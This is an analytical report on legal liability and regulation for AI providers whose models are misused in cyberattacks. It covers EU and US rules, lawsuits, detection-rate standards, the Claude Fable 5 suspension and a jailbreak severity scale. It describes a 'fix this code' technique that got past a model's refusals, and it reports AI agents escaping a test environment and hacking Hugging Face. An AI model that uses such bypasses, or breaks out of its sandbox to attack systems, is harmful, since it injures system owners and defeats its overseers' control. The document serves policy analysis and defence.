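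American providers have made a similar argument under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as publishers of information that someone else provided. 정 reports that AI companies have cited Section 230 in lawsuits over chatbots, and have also argued that the First Amendment protects a model's answers as speech. Both arguments look weaker when an agent logs into a server with a stolen password, because logging in is an action rather than speech and the instructions come from the provider's model.

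### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), a victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. Software counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, although free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity does not. A contract cannot exclude this liability, so a cap in a provider's terms would not apply.

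The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so they probably fall under the old rules unless their makers later change them substantially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the maker presented it, how people will foreseeably use it, what it can learn after release, and whether it meets safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. They may also consider the period after release if the maker still controls the product, as the provider of a hosted model does. A product is not defective merely because a rival's is better. People cannot reasonably expect a model to recognise every intruder,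 because some intruders send the same words as testers. It is easier to argue that people may expect a provider to fix a jailbreak it has known about for months.

Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the damage. The directive's example is someone who exploits a security weakness. If an intruder uses such a weakness to get into an insulin pump and injures the patient, the pump's maker cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the intruder. If a model wrote the exploit, the weakness was still in the pump, so to hold the model's provider liable, the patient would have to persuade a court that the model was also defective because it wrote the exploit.

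The directive allows compensation only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, and neither pure economic loss nor a breach of privacy is enough by itself.

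| Result of an attack | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| A patient suffers an injury when a medical device fails | Yes |
| A family loses the photographs on its home computer | Yes |
| A clinic pays to restore its records | No |
| An intruder copies patients' records but leaves them intact | No, unless a patient suffers a recognised psychological injury |
| A factory loses a week's production | No |

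The clinic would therefore recover nothing under the directive, even if it were in Paris and the model were plainly defective. Each country's ordinary law still governs most losses from cyberattacks on businesses. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a victim suing an AI provider because a customer used its model to break into the victim's systems. The press may have missed such a lawsuit, and companies may have settled claims privately.

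The reported hacking cases concern attacks by the providers' own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law and wants court orders rather than damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Because LASST was not the victim, it has to show its own injury, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. Its founder said that Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action.

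Four other nonprofits filed a broader suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. Days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed its models without adequate monitoring and safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the allegation that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

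These plaintiffs avoid the hardest part of the clinic's case because no outside criminal chose the target. OpenAI ran the tests itself, without Hugging Face's permission. LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. That law would help the clinic less because developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault, and a provider will make all those arguments if a human intruder gave the orders.

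The suits over users' violent crimes and harassment are closer to the clinic's case, because in each one a user did the harm and the plaintiff blames the provider for failing to prevent it. The family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence*). Bot Mutiny also mentions a suit by British Columbia, which alleges that OpenAI could have prevented a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. If courts accept that providers owe a duty to such victims, a hacked business could try to extend the reasoning to its own case, but it would still have to explain why a duty to protect lives should also cover financial losses.

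### Does imperfect detection help or hurt a provider?

A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner produce fake psychological reports that he used to harass her. She claims negligence, design defect and failure to warn, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her lawyers at Edelson PC (2026) add that OpenAI's safety system had flagged the man for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account. If so, detection gave OpenAI a warning it would not otherwise have had, which Doe can use against it.

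A flag is stronger evidence against a provider the more it shows that the provider knew of a specific danger. An automated flag proves little by itself. But if a trained reviewer reads the conversation, recognises an attack on a named hospital and leaves the account open, a jury may well find that the provider knew enough to act. Providers therefore take on some legal risk when they send flags to reviewers without giving them the time or authority to respond.

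Detection can also create a duty, because a company that undertakes to protect someone may become liable if it does so carelessly, even if it had no duty to begin with. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim, known as negligent undertaking, among several others. The clinic would struggle to prove it. American courts traditionally require physical harm, and also that the defendant made the danger worse, took over someone else's duty to the victim, or led people to rely on its protection. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude did not lead the clinic to weaken its own security. A hospital that cancelled its own monitoring because a provider promised to detect every attack would have a better argument, which is one reason for providers to publish their failure rates.

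A plaintiff could use a provider's published miss rates against it, such as OpenAI's finding that its GPT-5.6 monitors missed about one in five cases in a difficult cybersecurity test. But negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfect results, and a company that measures its misses and works to reduce them looks more careful than one that never checked. The plaintiff would need to identify a feasible improvement that the provider unreasonably rejected. An internal memo describing a known jailbreak that nobody fixed would be much stronger evidence than the miss rate.

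Repairs made after an attack carry less legal risk. US federal courts and courts in many states generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise leave dangers in place. A provider can therefore update its classifiers the day after a break-in without conceding that the old ones were inadequate.

Imperfect enforcement helped Cox defend itself against secondary liability. Its warnings, suspensions and few terminations counted as evidence that it had discouraged piracy, although the record companies considered them feeble. *Taamneh* is less helpful to a provider that screens every request, because the social media companies in that case benefited from having been passive, with little or no screening before users uploaded material. A model provider that inspects each request before answering it cannot claim to be passive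 in the same way, but answering a request that its filters missed still does not show that it wanted to help the intruder.

Choosing not to monitor for misuse would be risky for a provider in a negligence case, because failing to monitor a known danger can itself be the breach. An American court might still find that the provider knew about the misuse, since courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. In the EU, a claimant with a plausible case under the new directive can ask a court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

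The law still gives providers an uneven incentive to detect attacks. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as a direct financial incentive to find and prevent risks before release. That incentive depends on victims being able to win in court, and a hacked business's claim faces serious doubts about duty, causation and whether its kind of loss is recoverable. A provider's lawyers may therefore worry more about the few flags that a reviewer read and dismissed than about the many attacks that nobody noticed. CSIS's *Who Pays?*, a study of the economic effects of AI-powered cyberattacks, urges the US government to clarify liability law.

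## What public rules require of providers beforehand

Liability law can help the clinic only after an intruder has copied its records. Other rules apply before any attack, mainly to the few companies that train the most capable models, and require providers to publish plans, test their models and report serious incidents. None requires a provider to detect a particular share of intruders or limits how many legitimate testers it may block.

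| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as in California | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
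| Must they detect misuse? | They must reduce the risk, and monitoring is one way | No, but they must publish a safety plan and follow it | No, but they must publish a safety plan and follow it | They promise internal controls, mostly on models' own behaviour |
| What they must report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Findings to a committee of their own board |
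| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's emergency services office receives reports and the attorney general enforces | A new office in the financial services department, and the attorney general | An auditor that the company hires |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | None |

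The company that built the coding assistant in the clinic example would have these duties only if it trained a model of this size itself.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test such a model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article that imposes these duties does not mention monitoring users.

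The Commission published a more specific Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it or show that they comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess. It covers help with large, sophisticated attacks, such as making them easier for unskilled people or automating the search for vulnerabilities. Signatories decide how much risk is acceptable, and must then adopt appropriate safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks. The code's examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, all of which providers already do. Providers could choose other methods, but a company that offered a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 with no monitoring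 would struggle to show that its safeguards were appropriate.

Under the code, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. If the clinic were in Paris and the breach counted as serious, Anthropic would have to tell the AI Office. But the deadline starts only when the provider learns of its model's involvement, so a provider that never noticed the intruder would not have to report anything.

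The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the flagship models released in 2026 do not get this extra time. To fine a provider for weak misuse detection, the Commission would have to show that the provider's safeguards were inadequate, and neither the Act nor the code specifies how many attacks an adequate safeguard may miss.

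### California and New York

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

This definition leaves out most of the misuse that providers try to detect. People chose the targets and approved the main steps in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so it would probably have fallen outside the definition even if it had caused a billion dollars of damage. The clinic's $2 million loss is also far too small to qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both state laws count only harm from a single incident. A thousand separate break-ins like the clinic's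 would therefore not qualify, even though they would cost $2 billion in total.

Still, SB 53 can make a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If the plan includes monitoring for cyber misuse and the company stops monitoring without saying so, the attorney general can sue. This encourages careful engineering, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in their plans.

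New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline and a dedicated office to oversee developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that state laws of this kind cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million. The main duties cover only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that minimum.

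Companies' published plans vary a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum collected the cyber thresholds at which its members add safeguards. Meta's include a model that can take over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Amazon's threshold is a model that materially helps a moderately skilled attacker, beyond what public tools offer, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. These thresholds determine when a company needs stronger safeguards, but they don't specify how well those safeguards must work.

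### The executive order and the Accord

No federal statute yet imposes comparable duties. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 aims to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). It also directs agencies to work with companies to strengthen public and private computer systems. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, are to form a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse does not require providers to look for intruders, but it could protect the clinic from one that no provider notices, because an exploit is useless once the owner has repaired the flaw.

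The order also led to a voluntary testing framework. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) explains that companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. These tests can measure how much a model could help an attacker, but not how many attackers the provider will catch after release. The government also has stronger powers, and in June it used an export-control order to have Claude Fable 5 suspended.

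In September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company sets up internal controls, and an internal team checks that they work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

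The controls have to cover cybersecurity risks, which could include misuse by customers. But the Accord's specific commitment on hacking is that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It followed several incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests. When an intruder asks a model to get past a login check and it succeeds, the model has done what its user intended. A company could therefore stop its models from breaking into systems without being asked and still fail to detect many intruders who use them.

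The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies accepted in December:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

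Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which again describes controls meant to stop models from entering systems "in unexpected ways". The auditors may therefore give little attention to misuse by customers in the first audits.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A company could therefore hire a lenient evaluator, and outsiders might not find out.

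Some auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement for outside assessments a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers' firms sell audits and would gain from such rules, but cheap, undemanding audits are a real risk when the company under review pays for them.

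### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law, for regulating the most capable models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER bill is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version, described in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would require companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish a safety plan, undergo a yearly audit and report critical incidents. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. Each violation would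 carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so one lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, ten times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. Trahan released an updated summary on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, and the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Other details may also have changed.

The July version would cover some misuse that California's law leaves out. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon, if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". This condition reflects the idea of uplift, but the harm must still exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion. The rest of the definition covers a model's own conduct, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language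 to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted in August to add language on containing models after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

The verification organisation would judge whether a company's precautions keep a model's catastrophic risk below its expected benefits. This is a weak test for a detector. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $1 million improvement to its classifiers would halve the harm. The model would pass without the improvement, but leaving it out would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula, because it costs far less than the $5 billion in expected harm it would prevent.

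Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill would require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The regulator could refuse if a model's safeguards against intruders were poor or if the model was prone to breaking into systems unprompted.

The **SAFE AI** discussion draft is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, which could cover misuse.

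The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is unclear whether this would help the clinic, because the user intended the break-in, even though the developer did not. The draft would let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

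All three bills are unlikely to pass soon. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Outside Congress, the advocacy group ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a letter urging the Senate to adopt mandatory, government-set standards and independent audits. The letter does not include a proposed detection rate.

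### Should the rules set a minimum detection rate?

No law in force sets a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate, and neither does the Accord. The published accounts of the three bills include no such figures. The companies could include some in the internal standards due in January, but they will write those standards for themselves. Under SAFE AI, the government could set the figures.

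Unless rules set numerical limits on a classifier's errors, an auditor judging whether it works can do little more than compare it with the company's own plan. Limits could also correct a provider's incentives, since the provider bears only part of the harm from a missed attack or a blocked tester. A minimum recall would protect the owners of target systems, and a maximum false-positive rate would protect testers. A rule would need both, because a provider could reach 100% recall by blocking every security request.

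EU payment rules offer a precedent. A payment company can skip the extra identity check on an online card payment of up to €500 if its software rates the payment low-risk and fraud accounts for no more than 0.01% of the value of such payments. The company chooses how to detect fraud, and regulators check the fraud rate. This works because customers complain about payments they did not make, so the company soon learns what its software missed. An AI provider seldom gets that information, because a clinic whose systems were broken into, for example, may never discover that the intruder used an AI model, or which one.

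A regulator would therefore have to rely on tests with requests whose correct labels it already knows. If a detector misses a share p of malicious requests, the chance that it catches all of n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 1% and n = 300. Catching all 300 is therefore good evidence that the detector's recall is at least 99% on requests of that kind. Similar evidence for a false-positive rate below 0.01% would require about 30,000 legitimate requests with no wrongful flags, which is feasible for an automated test.

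The test requests are hard to choose because the mix affects a detector's score. Suppose a detector catches 99% of blatant requests and 60% of carefully disguised ones. Its recall is 95.1% if nine in ten test requests are blatant, but 63.9% if only one in ten is. With a legal minimum of 90%, the provider would pass the first test and fail the second. Providers would also train their systems on any test that became public, so the regulator would have to keep the requests secret and replace them often.

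A rule can set accuracy targets that no detector could meet from text alone. In the earlier example with two wordings, such a detector's recall could be at most 50 percentage points above its false-positive rate. A rule that required 90% recall and at most 5% false positives would need a gap of at least 85 points. Providers could comply only by using other evidence, most obviously the user's identity. The rule could therefore lead them to require a passport from anyone asking about login security, even if no legislator had voted for identity checks.

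There is also little agreement on what to measure. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies have no shared definition of "significant" uplift, and that thresholds based directly on risk are hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that the evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits in a blueprint for federal rules depend on methods that "do not yet exist".

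A required minimum score can also go out of date quickly. A minimum of 60% on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak test would have barred GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59.0%, in July, but GPT-6 Astra would have passed easily in September with 91.5%.

These are good reasons not to set a fixed percentage in statute for now, but they are weaker reasons to let providers keep their error rates private. A regulator could require every large provider to take the same secret, regularly renewed test and publish its recall and false-positive rate. After a year or two, the regulator would have evidence about what a reasonable minimum might be. The auditors whom the six companies must hire by 31 December could start sooner by agreeing on a common test, although the companies would still have to consent to publishing the results.

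## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the standard for adequate safeguards

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic then cut off every user for more than two weeks. The dispute that followed was largely about how good a model's safeguards have to be, and no law sets a minimum score for them.

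### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable. Anthropic disputed this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said the hacker had talked the model out of some refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. It also said the hacker had obtained only information that was already public.

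Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable. Its researchers found a way to make the model reveal software flaws, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

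Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or providing it to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

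Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised two presidents, thinks the administration really wanted this outcome.

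On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat, according to Anthropic. Officials explained the decision in press briefings, in posts on X and, a month later, in testimony to Congress.

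Officials said the model itself was dangerous. One told Axios that it had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). They did not restrict rival models because, in their view, none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

They also blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that when officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the jailbreak, he said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

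Another reported reason, unrelated to the safeguards, was that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic told Albergotti that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. He said no other department had needed to review the letter before it went out.

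The letter came a day after Jassy called Bessent, which left little time to assess the bypass. Officials already knew about the model, but accounts of their role differ. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it. Axios' source said only that the government had not objected.

A bypass of Fable's safeguards also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Concern about who was using Mythos explains that better. It also fits the fact that Mythos came back first, for organisations on an approved list, despite having fewer safeguards. Officials seem to have cared at least as much about who had access as about what the classifiers blocked.

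Some lawyers doubt that the government had the power to do this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, and called its legal basis "very shaky".

### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability-disclosure expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She describes the report's experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with vulnerabilities planted in it. Fable refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but it produced repairs when they asked it to "fix this code". They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested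 the repairs.

Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. But Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. The test scripts could also help an attacker, because one way to test a repair is to run the attack it should stop, and that attack will still work on any system without the repair. This may explain why Moussouris described only tests, while Anthropic reported on 30 June that Fable had, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

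Anthropic repeated the experiment with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter urging the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

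These results are good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable that they could not have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what someone else might have got with the same request. If every model can find the flaws in a test, the test cannot show which model would find harder ones. If an attacker had asked Fable to fix a program containing a flaw that only Fable could find, Fable might have revealed that flaw too, unless the classifiers had recognised how demanding the search was. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the Amazon code does not seem to have contained a flaw hard enough to reveal such an ability.

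### Can one bypass show that safeguards are inadequate?

Anthropic objected most strongly to the standard the order implied. It doubts that any provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, so it wrote that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

Whether a model meets such a standard depends heavily on how many people test it. Suppose that each tester has an independent 0.1% chance of finding some bypass. With 100 testers, the chance that nobody finds one is about 90%. With 5,000, it is 0.7%, although the safeguards are the same. A popular model, or one whose provider invites outside testing, would therefore be more likely to fail than an obscure one. Providers would also have a reason to discourage researchers from reporting bypasses.

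The government still had a reasonable case for a short pause. Anthropic itself had said, while restricting Mythos to selected partners, that no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Outsiders got past Fable's safeguards within days of its launch, and officials could not immediately know how much further the technique could be taken. A small chance of very great harm can justify refusing a single request under the blocking rule, and the same reasoning can justify withdrawing a model while experts examine a bypass.

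But the pause also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Officials did not publish a test that Anthropic had to pass to end the suspension. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export limits on AI models may be justified, told CyberScoop that such decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards" (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

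### The new classifier and CAISI's verdict

Anthropic trained the additional classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This rate covers one known method, so it does not measure how many malicious requests of other kinds Fable would catch, or how well the classifier handles new variations of that method. A persistent attacker could also retry until one attempt got through. Anthropic says that in the few cases where the model answers, the information may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

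Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the fix also caused the extra false alarms in routine coding mentioned earlier. Anthropic did not say how many there would be. In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published no test results with this claim. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier can't fully explain why the government lifted the controls. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5,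 Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

A month later, FAR.AI, an independent nonprofit that tests models' safeguards, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The government had therefore restricted a model with stronger safeguards than some rivals it left unrestricted. The restriction could still make sense if Fable's underlying abilities were much more dangerous, as officials believed.

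FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting of defences that at least some developers already use. A regulator could apply this standard more easily than a ban on all bypasses, because each defence is known to be practical. However, the defences might not be sufficient for a more capable model.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

A more workable standard would consider how much a bypass lets an attacker do. Anthropic distinguishes three grades of jailbreak.

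- A **minor** jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked but that is very unlikely to do harm. Usually the request falls within Anthropic's safety margin.
- A **narrow harmful** jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. For example, it might get the model to write a working exploit for one kind of login page but fail for everything else.
- A **universal** jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. An intruder could use the same technique to break in, steal passwords and then write ransomware.

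Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June minor, including Amazon's. Nobody had found a universal one by then, although Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

Grading jailbreaks by breadth matters most in a long attack, where a narrow jailbreak may get the intruder past only one step. One step can still be enough, because a narrow jailbreak that revealed an unknown flaw in widely used banking software could do more damage than a universal one that enabled only well-known attacks.

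### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that measures these differences in more detail. The company had been developing the idea with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each jailbreak is scored on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
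| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

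The sum of the scores determines the level, which is CJS-0 (none or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would be rated CJS-0, even though it needed only three words and the press had published them.

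Scorers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak produced an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, if nobody could fix it soon, or if an attacker could combine it with other known jailbreaks. Scorers need this discretion because a simple sum can understate a serious danger. Suppose each of the four axes runs from 0 to 4. A technique that gives experts a huge advantage against one target, but is secret and hard to use, might score 4 on one axis and 0 on the rest. A weak technique that scores 1 on every axis would get the same total.

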